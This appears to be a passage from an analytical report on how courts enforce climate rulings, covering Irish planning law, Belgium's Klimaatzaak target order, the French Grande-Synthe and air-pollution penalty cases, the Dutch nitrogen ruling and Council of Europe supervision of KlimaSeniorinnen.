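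The ministry may well approve the same fields again after a longer assessment. By then the companies will have spent money and started production, which makes refusal expensive. A court could avoid some of this by hearing such cases before construction begins or by stopping work while the case continues. Quashing would then be closer to a halting order.

### Better paperwork, or lower emissions?

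One criticism of quashing is that a government can respond by writing a better document and emitting just as much. The Norwegian case fits this criticism so far, and the Irish case gives it some support. Irish plans have become much more detailed since 2017, but the projected cut in emissions has recently shrunk. In 2023, when the plan now before the Supreme Court was new, the EPA projected that Irish emissions could fall by up to 29% by 2030. Its 2026 projection implies a fall of about 25%.

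This evidence is limited because nobody knows what Irish emissions would have been if the 2017 plan had survived, and economic growth and new data centres affect the forecasts as well as climate policy. In England, the first judgment did not prevent a second unlawful plan, although the missing information was different. In 2024 the UK's official climate advisers found credible plans for only about a third of the cuts needed by 2030. The government had been much more optimistic in its calculations, which is a good reason to make ministers consider delivery risk, though they may still not act on it.

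But detailed plans can have legal effects of their own. The 2015 Act required Irish public bodies only to have regard to the national climate plan. Since 2021, section 15 has required them to act consistently with it "in so far as practicable". A case about a wind farm in County Laois showed the effect of this change. Planners had refused Coolglass permission because the wind farm would conflict with the local development plan, and the company went to court.

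In January 2025 the High Court quashed the planners' refusal to approve the wind farm. Lexxion's *C2LI Litigation Brief #1/2025* (2025) reports that the court also found that Ireland was not complying with its climate legislation and that this breached Article 8. The Supreme Court upheld the result in February 2026 on the narrower ground that the planners should have considered whether section 15 required them to think about approving the wind farm despite the local plan. It sent the application back without telling the planners what to decide.

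The national plan had become a standard for judging decisions about individual turbines. A vague plan would be much less useful, because almost any decision is consistent with a promise of further research. Section 15 does not always favour lower emissions, though. Opponents of a data centre in County Clare also relied on it and lost in the High Court. Humphreys, who had also decided the Laois case, held that planners could consider net emissions, including the effect of agreements to buy renewable electricity.

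Planners seem to have changed their approach. The Irish Times' *Just four green projects rejected* (2026) reported in July that they had turned down only four renewable energy projects since a judge accused them of undermining climate goals. The planning commission said the Supreme Court's ruling now informed its decisions. Better applications or changes in planning policy may partly explain the low number of rejections, and the connection with the 2020 judgment is indirect, since parliament had to strengthen section 15 first. But each approved wind farm that replaces gas power will reduce emissions, which quashing the 2017 plan could not do by itself.

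## Klimaatzaak: one target for three governments, with the penalty postponed

The Irish and English judges could measure a climate plan against a statute. In Belgium, the only climate targets binding every level of government came from EU law. Campaigners wanted deeper cuts, so they relied on human rights and the general duty of care. Two courts in Brussels agreed that Belgian governments had broken the law but disagreed about the remedy. In 2021 the first court declared the breach but refused to order anything. In 2023 the appeal court ordered an emissions cut of at least 55% from 1990 levels by 2030.

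### Four governments in one lawsuit

Klimaatzaak (Dutch for "climate case") is an association of concerned citizens. It sued in June 2015 with 8,422 individuals, and another 50,164 people joined later. Roger Cox, a lawyer from the *Urgenda* case, also worked on this one. The claimants first asked for emissions cuts of 40%, or at least 25%, by 2020 and 55%, or at least 40%, by 2030.

In Belgium, the federal government shares responsibility for climate policy with the regions of Flanders, Wallonia and Brussels, which handle the environment, planning, building rules and renewable energy. Slautsky (2024) explains in *Climate litigation, separation of powers and federalism à la belge* that the Belgian system protects the regions' autonomy but gives them few legal reasons to cooperate. Their interests also differ. Flanders depends heavily on the port of Antwerp and the petrochemical industry around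 it, while Wallonia is still recovering from the closure of its coal and steel industries. Klimaatzaak sued all four governments.

The case took six years to reach a first judgment. The parties disputed whether the court should hear it in French or Dutch, and the Court of Cassation, Belgium's highest civil court, did not settle on French until 2018. When judges ruled on the merits, 2020 had already passed, and the argument about future cuts concerned 2030.

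### Why the first court refused an order

On 17 June 2021 the French-speaking Court of First Instance in Brussels held that the climate policies of all four governments violated Articles 2 and 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. It also found the governments at fault under the Belgian Civil Code, which requires anyone who causes harm through fault to repair it. A public authority is at fault if it breaks a binding rule or is less careful than a prudent authority would be.

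But the court would not set a target. It thought the size and speed of Belgium's cuts, and how the governments shared them, had to be "the result of a political decision". ClimaTalk's *VZW Klimaatzaak v Kingdom of Belgium* (2025) explains that the court did not think it could remove an authority's discretion by setting its duties. Slautsky calls the claimants' victory mainly symbolic, since the governments now knew they were breaking the law but had no figure or date to meet.

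The court had reasons for its caution. Omega Law's *Vlaams Gewest / Klimaatzaak* (2023), a letter advising the Flemish environment minister on a possible further appeal, summarises the Belgian rules. A court may order an authority to stop violating someone's rights. It may check whether a decision is lawful but not whether it is wise, and it may not tell an authority how to use its discretion. Judges also may not set general rules for people outside the case. On the traditional view, this means a court cannot order a government to legislate at all.

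More recent Belgian writing is less strict. According to Omega Law, some scholars accept that a court can order an authority to reach a goal if that goal already follows from the law and the authority remains free to choose the means. They reason that people whose rights the state violates need an effective remedy. The second judgment depends on whether a 55% cut already follows from the law.

### The order of 30 November 2023

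Both sides appealed. By then the claimants wanted much more than in 2015. They argued that the governments should aim for an 81% cut by 2030, but asked the court to order a cut of 61%, according to Freshfields' *Belgium’s ‘climate case’* (2023).

The Brussels Court of Appeal confirmed that the federal state, Flanders and the Brussels region had violated human rights and the duty of care. It ordered them to take appropriate measures, in consultation with Wallonia, to cut Belgium's emissions to at least 55% below their 1990 level by 2030. According to Freshfields, this was only the second time, after *Urgenda*, that any court had imposed a binding, quantified cut on a state.

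The appeal court first had to decide whether it could enforce positive obligations, or duties to act. Belgian judges can apply a treaty provision directly only if it is clear and precise, and an earlier ruling by the Court of Cassation suggested that duties to act were too vague. The appeal judges thought this distinction between duties to act and duties to refrain was too simple. They held that a government violates Articles 2 and 8 if it fails to take the measures that the best available science shows to be the minimum. This made the articles precise enough for a court to apply, but the judges then had to work out what the minimum was.

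For 2020, the court relied on much the same science and diplomacy as the Dutch judges. It held that Belgium should have aimed to cut emissions by at least 25%, and by at least 30% once governments had agreed in Paris to aim for 1.5 °C. Flanders had aimed for 20%, as EU policy then required. The court cleared Wallonia because it had written a 30% target into law in 2014, had cut its emissions by 38.5%, and was preparing to put a 55% target for 2030 into law.

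Jenart, in *The Belgian Climate Case and rising (sea) levels*, questions the court's decision to clear one government while condemning the other three without distinguishing between them. The decline of coal and steel may also account for some of the fall in Wallonia's emissions. The court judged each government by its targets and results, so it did not have to separate the effects of policy from those of economic change, but this means a region can look careful because its factories closed.

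### How the court settled on 55%

The claimants had asked for 61%. The court chose 55%, though it accepted that a higher figure might be fairer. It thought the separation of powers allowed it to order only the minimum, so whenever the evidence supported more than one option, it took the less demanding one.

The court chose emissions paths that gave a 50% chance of staying below 1.5 °C. Paths with a 66% chance would have required deeper cuts.

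It also had to choose how to divide the world's remaining emissions among countries. It relied on studies that use "grandfathering", in which countries that have emitted more in the past may emit more in future. Suppose two countries with equal populations emit 90 and 10 million tonnes a year, and must together cut this to 50 million. Under grandfathering, both halve their emissions, so the larger emitter keeps 45 million tonnes. If every person had an equal share, it would keep 25 million, a cut of 72%.

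The court knew that grandfathering might be unjust to poorer countries, but it held that judges had no power to choose a level of cuts they found desirable or fair in view of Belgium's past emissions. Matthias Petel and Norman Vander Putten explain on Verfassungsblog (2023) that the court thought it could set only the target that followed from the least demanding way of sharing the effort.

The figure also had political support. The European Climate Law of 2021 requires the EU as a whole to cut its emissions by at least 55% by 2030, and the judges treated this as evidence of a European consensus. Klimaatzaak had also first asked for 55% in 2015.

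The Brussels court set a percentage that left out historical responsibility. The Dutch court in the Bonaire case later held that rich countries owe more than the average, but it named no percentage. A court that sets a number is under pressure to choose one that almost nobody can call excessive, so claimants may get a precise order that demands less than they think justice requires.

### The argument over court-set targets

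Slautsky points out that setting a target involves choosing not only a percentage but also a deadline, whether one figure should cover every sector, how much flexibility to allow and whether to add interim targets. These choices affect who bears the cost, and a court may not have the expertise to make them. Slautsky thinks cases in which judges set the target are more sensitive than those in which they only hold a government to a target it chose itself.

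Some critics call the ruling undemocratic because, they say, unelected judges used vague provisions to replace decisions that elected politicians had debated and voted on. Slautsky cites the lawyer and academic Jürgen Vanpraet among them. The Flemish environment minister, Zuhal Demir, called the ruling judicial activism and complained that it came from "French-speaking" judges.

Omega Law's objection is more technical. It argues that no citizen has a right to a particular level of emissions cuts and that no legal rule contained the levels the judges set. In its view, the court therefore made a rule itself, which Belgian judges may not do. It also argues that the court should have asked whether Flanders had made its decisions carefully, taking account of the other interests it had to protect. The judges instead held that below the 55% minimum "there is no longer any need to arbitrate with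 other interests", such as economic growth or social cohesion.

The appeal court gave several reasons why it could make the order:

- Belgian climate policy had failed for years, and harm was certain if nobody contained climate change.
- People whose rights were at stake needed effective protection.
- The threat was grave and urgent, and every state had to do its share.
- The order set only a minimum, several years ahead, at a level that the EU had already approved.
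- The governments could choose whatever measures they liked.

Courts in such cases tend to stress the last reason, and the Dutch Supreme Court had relied on it too. It is a good answer to the complaint that judges are running energy or transport policy, since the Belgian governments could still decide whether to tax fuel, insulate houses or close factories. But it doesn't answer Omega Law, whose complaint is about the goal, because the governments still couldn't choose a target below 55%.

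The strength of the order therefore depends on the legal basis for the 55%. The Convention contains no percentages, and the EU's 55% goal applies to the Union as a whole. Belgium's own EU target covers only sectors outside the emissions trading system, such as transport and buildings, where it must cut emissions by 47% from 2005 levels by 2030. The court used the Convention to establish a duty to do a minimum share, and the EU figure as evidence of what that share was. The Dutch judges had taken a similar step when they applied a range for developed countries as a group to the Netherlands, and both steps are open to the same objection.

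The judges, however, took a number that EU governments had already approved for the Union, and rejected the claimants' higher figures. If judges may never infer a minimum from science and widely accepted goals, a government could violate the right to life by doing too little, and no court could say how much would be enough. The first judgment left the claimants in roughly that position.

Several legal scholars welcomed the appeal ruling. Slautsky defends the court partly by arguing that parliaments are not well suited to slow, global problems, because future generations and people abroad have no vote. Slautsky would therefore divide the work between courts and parliaments issue by issue, according to what each does well. The European Court of Human Rights similarly warned in the Swiss case that short-term interests may prevail in politics, and treated this as an added reason for judicial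 review.

This argument supports some role for courts more clearly than it supports a particular number. A parliament's neglect of future generations is a reason to make it explain itself or set its own long-term targets, as the German court did. The 55% figure is justified only if the minimum was also clear enough for a judge to identify. Slautsky doubts that the political consensus was as firm as the Belgian court thought, given how Flemish politicians and business groups reacted. But politicians may accept a goal in general and object once somebody can enforce it, so their reaction is weak evidence that no consensus existed.

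### Repairing harm by preventing more of it

Belgian lawyers also disagree about whether the old Civil Code allowed courts to order the prevention of future harm. Belgian courts normally order the person at fault to undo the harm, or to pay money instead. The appeal court presented its order as a way of undoing harm and awarded no money, but an order about emissions in 2030 looks more like prevention.

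Omega Law argues that it did not. On this view, the Code provides a remedy only after a fault has caused harm, and a court can order someone to act only if there is a separate legal duty to enforce. Other Belgian scholars read the duty of care as a duty to avoid causing harm in the first place.

The court partly avoided the problem by finding that harm had already happened. It accepted that people had suffered climate anxiety and lost a chance to avoid some effects of warming, and it held that the governments' past failures had used up too much of the remaining carbon budget. This last harm fits the remedy best, because deeper cuts later can make up for some of the excess emissions. It is harder to see how those cuts would repair anxiety people have already felt. The Convention also gave the court a separate duty to enforce, so the order might survive even if the Civil Code argument failed.

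### What Flanders could argue from EU law

In January 2024 the Flemish minister's office received a second legal opinion, this one on EU law. In *Analyse van Unierechtelijke argumenten tegen het klimaatarrest*, Sottiaux, Roes and colleagues (2024) based one argument on the emissions trading system. EU treaties let a member state adopt stricter protective measures than EU environmental law requires. But they argued that stricter limits on Flemish factories would protect nothing, because companies elsewhere would use the spare permits. The Dutch state had also raised this "waterbed effect" in *Urgenda*. They also argued that stricter limits would undermine the system's purpose of making cuts wherever they cost least.

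One reply is that a government could buy permits and leave them unused. Sottiaux and colleagues answer that buying them on a large scale might disrupt the market and conflict with EU law.

The argument is much weaker outside the trading system, as they acknowledge. The EU regulation that covers transport, buildings and similar sectors describes national targets as minimum contributions and expressly permits stricter ones. Flanders also has trouble showing that the order is stricter than EU law in these sectors. The EU's overall goal of 55% below 1990 corresponds to an average cut in them of about 40% from 2005 levels, while Belgium's own target is 47%. Sottiaux and colleagues conclude that since 2023 EU law has required more of Belgium than the court did, whereas Omega Law, which had not yet studied the emissions rules closely, told the minister that the court's standard was stricter. Both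 can be partly right, because the court also held that Flanders should have adopted 55% by 2019, when the EU was still aiming for 40%.

The opinion also argues that the Brussels appeal judges should have referred a question to the Court of Justice of the European Union, the only court that can declare an EU law invalid. On this argument, when the judges held that Flanders violated human rights while following the EU's targets, they implicitly held that the targets themselves violated human rights. Jenart has also argued that they should have referred the question.

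A minimum is still valid when some states must do more than it requires. If EU law required a 40% cut and the Convention required 55% from Belgium, Belgium could obey both by cutting 55%. Sottiaux and colleagues reply that even minimum standards must respect fundamental rights, because they are meant to define the least protection people should have. That may be true of some minimum standards, but the EU's national climate targets also result from bargaining over costs.

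A narrower version of the complaint may be more promising. Flanders had expressly asked the appeal court to refer the question, and Sottiaux and colleagues found no reasons in the judgment for the refusal. Under the European Convention, a failure to give reasons can itself make a trial unfair. The Court of Cassation could annul the ruling on that ground without deciding whether judges may set climate targets.

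Omega Law saw no reasonable chance that an appeal would overturn the findings that the courts had jurisdiction and that Klimaatzaak and the individuals could sue. It did suggest arguing that Articles 2 and 8 protect particular people and do not cover a general danger to the whole population. The European Court of Human Rights weakened that argument in April 2024, when it held in the Swiss case that Article 8 requires states to protect people against climate change.

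### One target and no division of the effort

The court ordered the three governments to reach a national result together and left them to agree with Wallonia on how to divide the effort. In its view, the absence of an agreement did not excuse any government's own lack of ambition and results. The Dutch court later took a similar view, that a country cannot use its constitutional structure as a defence.

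If Belgium misses the target, Flanders could say that it had done its part and that Brussels had not. Brussels could blame the federal government, and all three could point to Wallonia, which is under no order but whose emissions count towards the total. Emissions statistics would not settle who was at fault, because almost every tonne is emitted inside one of the regions, even the tonnes that federal taxes or transport policy might have prevented. Slautsky warns that the court may have to divide the effort itself, which would expose it to further accusations of meddling in politics.

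The order might still help the governments agree, because a region that holds out in negotiations now risks a penalty, when before it risked little. But a shared target can encourage each government to wait for the others, especially while nobody knows which of them would pay a penalty.

A fallback rule could have reduced the problem. The court could have given the governments a year to agree and ordered that, if they failed, each region must cut its own emissions by 55%. This division would have been crude and would have left the federal government's share undefined. But the governments could have replaced it with a better one at any time, and the court would have known whom to hold responsible for a region's failure.

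### Why the penalty had to wait

Klimaatzaak asked for a penalty payment of €1 million for each month of delay in reaching the 2030 target, starting on 1 August 2031. It also asked the court to make the governments hand over their emissions report for 2030, with a penalty of €10,000 for each day they were late.

The court postponed its decision on both requests. It wanted to see the official emissions figures for 2022 to 2024 and Belgium's updated energy and climate plan, which would help show what each government had to do. It had found the governments at fault up to the date of the judgment, but held that it could not assume they would remain so until 2030. The governments would therefore have a chance to obey before the court decided whether to threaten them with a financial penalty. Once the documents were available, either side could bring the case back.

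Under this arrangement, a court could review three years of results while the governments still had time to change course. The *Urgenda* order had no such interim check. The governments also had about seven years to comply, compared with five and a half in the Dutch case, which left more time for slow measures to work.

It has weaknesses too. The court set no date for the next hearing, so nothing happens unless a party asks for one. The energy and climate plan has to come from the governments the court had condemned, and Slautsky notes that Belgium persistently struggles to submit these plans on time. The court could have avoided these problems by scheduling a hearing for 2026 and deciding on whatever evidence was available.

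The proposed penalty was also small, at €12 million a year, or about one euro for each resident of Belgium. A government would probably care more about the embarrassment of paying it than about the money, and might pay if it thought the target was too expensive to meet. Jenart calls the court's explicit threat of a penalty original. The threat has more force while the amount is undecided, because the governments can't yet work out what disobeying would cost.

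### What has happened since

In April 2024, Flanders appealed to the Court of Cassation, which reviews points of law and does not reconsider the facts. The federal government did not join the appeal, although Prime Minister Alexander De Croo had dismissed such lawsuits as making no practical difference. According to Freshfields, the order remained enforceable during an appeal.

The Climate Litigation Database's *VZW Klimaatzaak v. Kingdom of Belgium & Others* lists the case as pending and has no ruling later than the appeal judgment. Countries normally report their emissions to the UN about 15 months after the year ends, so the figures for 2024 were due in spring 2026. The first of the court's two conditions for returning to the penalty should therefore now be met.

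In 2023, the appeal court noted that Belgium's emissions had risen in 2021. It also cited a projection that, even with additional policies, emissions outside the trading system would fall by only 34.4% by 2030. That was slightly short of Belgium's old EU target of 35% and well short of the new target of 47%.

In September 2026 the claimants started a campaign in the Brussels Parliament to demand that the governments obey the ruling. Klimaatzaak's *ALL RISE. Van arrest naar actie* accuses the governments of not carrying it out, and asks supporters to send written questions to their members of parliament. Klimaatzaak is a party to the case, so its account is not neutral, but it would hardly need this campaign if the binding order it won were working well. Slautsky warned in 2024 that the governments might ignore the ruling, as Belgian authorities had recently done with judgments on asylum and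 migration.

### From a target to a building freeze

Sottiaux and colleagues also expected that, after the judgment, Flemish officials who permitted a new factory or other large source of emissions would have to explain why it was compatible with a 55% cut. Before the judgment, officials could consider national climate goals when deciding on a building permit but did not have to. Judges might also demand general rules for assessing such projects, as they already had for nitrogen pollution. If Flanders failed to meet the target, opponents of new projects would find it much easier to force a partial stop to permits.

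A target order could therefore lead to a halting order, even though the court that set the target had avoided choosing any measures. The company that wanted to build the factory would bear the consequences of politicians' failure to cut emissions elsewhere.

In a separate case, a Brussels court directly ordered a halt to building on undeveloped sites larger than half a hectare. The order, issued on 29 October 2025, lasts until the Brussels region revises its land-use plan, or until 31 December 2026 at the latest.

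A freeze leaves the region, rather than the court, to decide how much open land Brussels should keep. It also stops developers from building before the region decides, which matters because a new plan can do little for land that has already been built on. People can check whether the region is obeying much sooner than they can with a 2030 emissions target. But the judges still had to choose a numerical threshold, half a hectare, even if it applies only temporarily.

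The effect on permits is unclear. Officials might refuse applications for the affected sites, or keep processing them but delay construction. Developers who already hold a permit have more to lose than those who have only applied.

The end date limits the harm to developers and to people who need homes, which answers one of the main objections to halting orders. India's restrictions on power lines, by contrast, lasted three years before the Supreme Court modified them. But the end date also weakens the pressure on the Brussels region. A government under an open-ended freeze can end it only by writing the missing rules, whereas the region can wait 14 months for the freeze to expire. The court could have kept more pressure on the region by requiring a progress report before the end date and reserving the power to extend the freeze if there was no good reason for the delay.

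## France and Strasbourg: who checks that a judgment is obeyed

The Brussels appeal court left it to the parties to return to court if the Belgian governments did too little. French law has a regular procedure for this, in which claimants can ask the Council of State (Conseil d'État) to check whether the government has obeyed a judgment. The judges can then order further measures or impose a penalty payment. The Council of State used this procedure from 2022 to 2025 in a climate case started by Grande-Synthe, a town near Dunkirk.

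### Grande-Synthe: the order of 2021

In November 2018 the mayor of Grande-Synthe asked the president, the prime minister and the environment minister to take every useful measure to cut French emissions. None of them answered within two months, which French law treats as a refusal. The town asked the Council of State to annul that refusal.

France's existing target was a 40% cut in emissions between 1990 and 2030. A decree of April 2020 had set a path towards it, with a carbon budget for each period and an indicative limit for each year. The only question was whether France could still follow that path.

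In *Commune de Grande-Synthe et autre* (Conseil d'État, 2021), the judges found that France could not meet its target of cutting emissions by 40% from 1990 levels by 2030 without further measures. Emissions had fallen by only 0.9% in 2019, and the path required cuts of about 3% a year from 2025. The much larger fall in 2020 was mainly due to the pandemic. The minister had more or less conceded that further measures were needed, telling the court that existing measures and a climate bill then before parliament would together achieve a cut of about 38%, so existing measures alone would fall short.

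At the time, France was within its emissions limit for 2019. But the decree had put off much of the work, since it required a cut of about 6% over the five years to 2023 and 12% over the next five. If the judges had looked only at current emissions, they could not have found a problem until it was too late to fix.

On 1 July 2021 the Council of State annulled the refusal. It reasoned that the annulment necessarily required the government to act, and gave the prime minister until 31 March 2022 to take the measures needed, but left the choice of measures to the government. In an earlier ruling it had rejected the town's request for a bill making climate a mandatory priority, because it has no jurisdiction over which bills the government proposes.

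### Judging in 2023 whether France would meet a target in 2030

Grande-Synthe went back to the Council of State the day after the deadline. The town and the city of Paris each asked for a penalty of €50 million for every half-year of delay, and a group of environmental organisations later asked for €75 million.

In *Commune de Grande-Synthe et autres* (Conseil d'État, 2023), the judges explained how they would check compliance. The government had to show that its measures, together with any it could still adopt in time, made the 2030 target "reasonably attainable". The judges would allow a safety margin for forecasting errors and possible delays by ministries. They would look first at past emissions and the outside events that had affected them, then at new measures, including any likely to raise emissions, and finally at what experts expected the measures to achieve.

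The evidence conflicted:

- The government submitted a projection that emissions would be just over 38% below their 1990 level in 2030. It argued that newer measures and the margin of error made 40% realistic.
- The environmental organisations submitted a consultancy's study of eleven indicators in transport, buildings and farming. Only three were on track: cycling, the number of homes with oil heating and the share of farmland growing legumes.
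- The High Council on Climate, an independent expert body that France created in 2018, had compared government measures with the 25 sector guidelines in the national climate strategy. It thought the measures were adequate for only six of them.

The judges gave most weight to the High Council, whose methods and conclusions no party had disputed. They did not consider the results of the government's model reliable enough, because nobody had checked whether earlier measures had cut emissions by as much as it predicted. The High Council had pointed out that emissions had fallen by about 1.7% a year since 2010, while the next two carbon budgets required a fall of about 3.2% a year.

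On 10 May 2023 the Council of State held that the government had not fully carried out the order. It set a new deadline of 30 June 2024 and required evidence of progress by the end of 2023 and again by the new deadline. It refused to impose a penalty, partly because the government had already made a serious effort.

This review was more searching than Germany's Federal Administrative Court allows, since claimants there have to bring a new case to challenge a forecast. It depended on an expert body that both sides trusted. Without the High Council, the judges would have had to choose between the government's model and a study its opponents had paid for. A court supervising an order about AI would need a similar body.

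### Why the case closed in 2025

On 24 October 2025 the judges held that the government had carried out both orders. *Commune de Grande-Synthe et autre* (Conseil d'État, 2025) compares French emissions with the indicative limits, which officials had by then adjusted slightly. The figures are in millions of tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent and leave out land use.

| Year | Emissions | Indicative limit | Margin |
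|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 436 | 445 | 9 |
| 2020 | 396 | 439 | 43 |
| 2021 | 420 | 426 | 6 |
| 2022 | 403 | 413 | 10 |
| 2023 | 376 | 400 | 24 |
| 2024 (estimate) | 369 | 384 | 15 |
| 2025 (estimate) | 366 | 370 | 4 |

A new government projection put the emissions cut by 2030 at 39.5%, counting only measures adopted by the end of 2023. The judges expected later measures to increase it. The High Council had also become more positive. It still criticised delays and poor coordination, but thought France could reach even the newer, stricter EU targets.

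The decision is defensible but somewhat generous. The margin shrank from 24 million tonnes in 2023 to an estimated 4 million in 2025. To reach the 40% target, emissions have to fall by 8 to 9 million tonnes a year from 2025 to 2030, but they fell by about 7 million in 2024 and 3 million in 2025. The judges mentioned that investment in climate measures had risen from about €100 billion in 2022 to €105 billion in 2025, but that increase was smaller than inflation. They could have waited another year to see whether emissions cuts kept slowing.

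The 40% target was also out of date. In 2023 the EU raised France's required cut in sectors such as transport and buildings from 37% to 47.5% below 2005 levels, and the French government drafted a strategy to cut total emissions by 50% from 1990 levels. The judges measured compliance against the targets in force on 1 July 2021 because their original ruling concerned those targets. In an English summary, *Greenhouse gas emissions* (2025), the Conseil d'État stresses that it did not decide whether France was meeting the new EU targets, so anyone who wants to enforce them has to bring a new case.

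A fixed standard is fair to the government, which would otherwise have to satisfy an order that kept changing. But it is a weakness where the law or the science changes quickly. Almost seven years passed between the mayor's letters and the end of the case, and by then France had legal duties that the supervision did not cover.

### The Affaire du siècle: making up for past emissions

Grande-Synthe's case was about future emissions. In 2019 four organisations, including Oxfam France and Greenpeace France, brought another case over France's past failures, according to a case note by one of them, Notre Affaire à Tous (2024). They called it the Affaire du siècle ("case of the century"). France had exceeded its first carbon budget, for 2015–2018, and they wanted the state to repair the ecological damage.

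On 14 October 2021 the administrative court in Paris put the excess at 15 million tonnes and gave the government until 31 December 2022 to make up for it. According to a conference programme from CR2D, a law research centre in Paris, the judges wanted this done quickly because the gases stay in the atmosphere for about a century and the damage builds up. A country can't undo its past emissions, but it can compensate by emitting a total of 15 million tonnes less than the path allows in later years.

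The organisations returned to court in 2023, arguing that the state had not done enough. They asked for a penalty of €1.1 billion, according to the law firm Linklaters' *Paris court rejects NGOs' request to order the French state to take*. That is about €73 per tonne of the original excess. The court held that the state had repaired the damage, though late, and refused to order anything more (*Association Oxfam France, Association Notre Affaire à Tous, Association Greenpeace France*, Tribunal administratif de Paris, 2023).

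The figures in the table above roughly support this result. French emissions were 6 million tonnes below the indicative limit in 2021 and 10 million below it in 2022, a total of 16 million. But provisional data for 2022 showed that emissions fell only 0.3% in the first nine months and much more in the last three, during the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

This kind of luck counts differently in the two French cases. In Grande-Synthe the judges were wary of cuts caused by a pandemic or a war, because such cuts are weak evidence of what emissions will be in 2030. The cause matters much less when the aim is to repair past damage, since each tonne not emitted helps the climate equally whatever the reason. A repair order is therefore easier to check, but a government can meet it without improving its policies.

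### What penalty payments have achieved

The French judges refused penalties in both climate cases, but the Council of State has made the government pay them in an air pollution case. In 2017 it ordered the state to adopt plans to bring nitrogen dioxide and fine particles below the legal limits, which come from an EU directive. The table shows what followed.

| Date | What the judges found | Penalty |
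|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | 13 urban areas exceeded the limits | None |
| July 2020 | 8 areas still did | Threat of €10 million per half-year |
| August 2021 | The state had still not done enough | €10 million |
| October 2022 | Some improvement, but continued breaches | €20 million for two half-years |
| November 2023 | 6 of the 8 areas now complied | €10 million for two half-years |

The total came to €40 million. The judges kept the full rate in 2022 because breaches continued despite improvements, as the Conseil d'État (2022) explained in a press release. They halved the rate the next year.

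Penalty payments normally go into the state budget, which would have been pointless here because the state was the one paying. The judges therefore chose other recipients, according to The Connexion's newspaper article *French government fined record €10m for inaction on air pollution*. Of the first €10 million, €8.8 million went to four public agencies working on energy, planning, health and industrial risks, according to the journal Revue Politique et Parlementaire. Regional air monitoring associations received €1.1 million. Friends of the Earth France, which had brought the case, received €100,000. Its share of the €20 million in 2022 was only €50,000, according to a decision by the Conseil d'État (2025).

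Most of the money therefore moved from one part of the state to another. This arrangement avoided rewarding campaigners for suing, and the agencies could spend the money on useful work. But it weakened the penalty, since a government could recover the money by cutting its grants to the same agencies. Even the full rate of €20 million a year was only about 30 cents per French resident.

Air quality did improve. According to the Conseil d'État, in April 2025 no area still exceeded the limit for fine particles, and nitrogen dioxide was almost within the limit in Lyon and close to it in Paris. It is hard to know how much the penalty contributed. Five of the 13 areas had already met the limits before the judges threatened a penalty, and pollution falls anyway as drivers replace old diesel cars.

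The timing suggests that the threat alone achieved little. By August 2021, a year after the judges made it, the authorities had not adopted or revised any air protection plans. Lyon's new plan came in November 2022, after the judges had ordered the state to pay €30 million. It included carpool lanes, lower speed limits on some roads and restrictions on older vehicles, according to *Air quality*, the Conseil d'État's English summary. Regular hearings may have mattered as much as the money, because ministers had to explain the lack of progress each time. These gains may not last, because six months after the judges credited Lyon's low-emission zone with reducing pollution, parliament was considering whether to abolish such zones.

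The Dutch nitrogen judgment used a different kind of penalty. Nitrogen compounds, largely from farming, damage heaths, bogs and other habitats. On 22 January 2025 the Hague District Court ordered the Dutch state to meet the existing legal target of bringing nitrogen below the harmful level on half the area of sensitive nature by the end of 2030. The state must give priority to the most vulnerable places. If it misses the target, it must pay Greenpeace €10 million, according to the law firm Loyens & Loeff's *Nitrogen case background*.

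According to an analysis on Verfassungsblog (2025), the Dutch court set a penalty in advance because a court had already ruled against Dutch nitrogen policy in 2019, and the government had since dropped its predecessor's measures without replacing them. The government had also cut a transition fund from €24 billion to €5 billion, as Seed Daily reported. The judges therefore had stronger reason to expect the state to disobey than the French judges had in Grande-Synthe.

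Yet €10 million is about one two-thousandth of the €19 billion that the government saved by cutting the fund. No finance ministry would restore the fund to avoid a penalty that small. The penalty may work better by embarrassing the Dutch government, which would have to give public money to the party that sued it. The penalty is also due only once, so it would give the state no further reason to hurry after 2030. The deadline is still four years away, so nobody can yet say whether the threat will change the result.

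### KlimaSeniorinnen: when politicians do the checking

The European Court of Human Rights took a different approach in the case that KlimaSeniorinnen, an association of older Swiss women, won in April 2024. *Watch this space (take 2)*, an analysis on EJIL: Talk!, explains that the Court listed what a climate framework must contain, but thought Switzerland, with help from the Committee of Ministers, was better placed than it was to choose the measures.

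The Committee of Ministers monitors whether states carry out the judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. It consists of the foreign ministers of the Council of Europe's member states, though diplomats do most of its work. It can ask a government for reports and criticise the government, and in serious cases it can send the dispute back to the court, but it can't impose a penalty payment.

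The Committee has reviewed the Swiss case three times. After the first review, in March 2025, the women's association and Greenpeace said the Committee had agreed with them that Switzerland was not doing enough. The second review, in September 2025, partly favoured each side. KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz's *Fourth communication in accordance with Rule 9* (2026) reports that the Committee strongly welcomed new rules closing the gap in Swiss climate law for 2025–2030. The Swiss parliament had passed the law behind those rules in March 2024, a few weeks before the judgment, so the judgment can't have prompted it.

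The Committee also said it could not settle how Switzerland should calculate its carbon budget. The association argues that the Swiss government has only projected the country's emissions under its present strategy, which shows how much of the world's remaining budget Switzerland intends to use rather than what its fair share would be. The Dutch minister's plan in the Bonaire case raises the same problem, because it sets targets first and works out the fair share from them.

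Diplomats have good reason to avoid such calculations, since they are not climate scientists and their own governments have a stake in the answer. The Committee instead invited Switzerland to consider an independent national body to monitor progress and recommend corrections. France had one, the High Council on Climate, and the judges in Grande-Synthe had relied on it heavily.

There was plenty for a Swiss body to examine. Switzerland is supposed to halve its emissions between 1990 and 2030, but in October 2025 the country's top climate official, Reto Burkard, told a conference in Bern that it would miss its targets "massively". The government planned to achieve a third of the reductions by paying for projects abroad. It needed certificates for 34 million tonnes and by then had them for 13,649 tonnes, or 0.04%.

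On 30 September 2026 the Swiss government told the Committee that it would not create a climate council. Boillet and Blattner (*Death by a Thousand Cuts*, 2026) see the refusal as part of a pattern of Swiss resistance since the judgment.

The Committee issued its third decision on 4 December 2026. It wants Switzerland to explain how it will meet the 2030 target, which the Committee thinks the country may miss under current plans, according to Ticinonews' *Il Consiglio d'Europa sollecita Berna dopo la condanna della CEDU* (2026). The Committee welcomed, however, an outside expert report that the Swiss government had commissioned. Switzerland must also explain how it will monitor its climate policy without a council, as Anliker (2026) reports in *KlimaSeniorinnen-Urteil*, a press release from the association and Greenpeace. The next review will take place by December 2027, according to Blick's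 *«Aînées pour le climat»* (2026).

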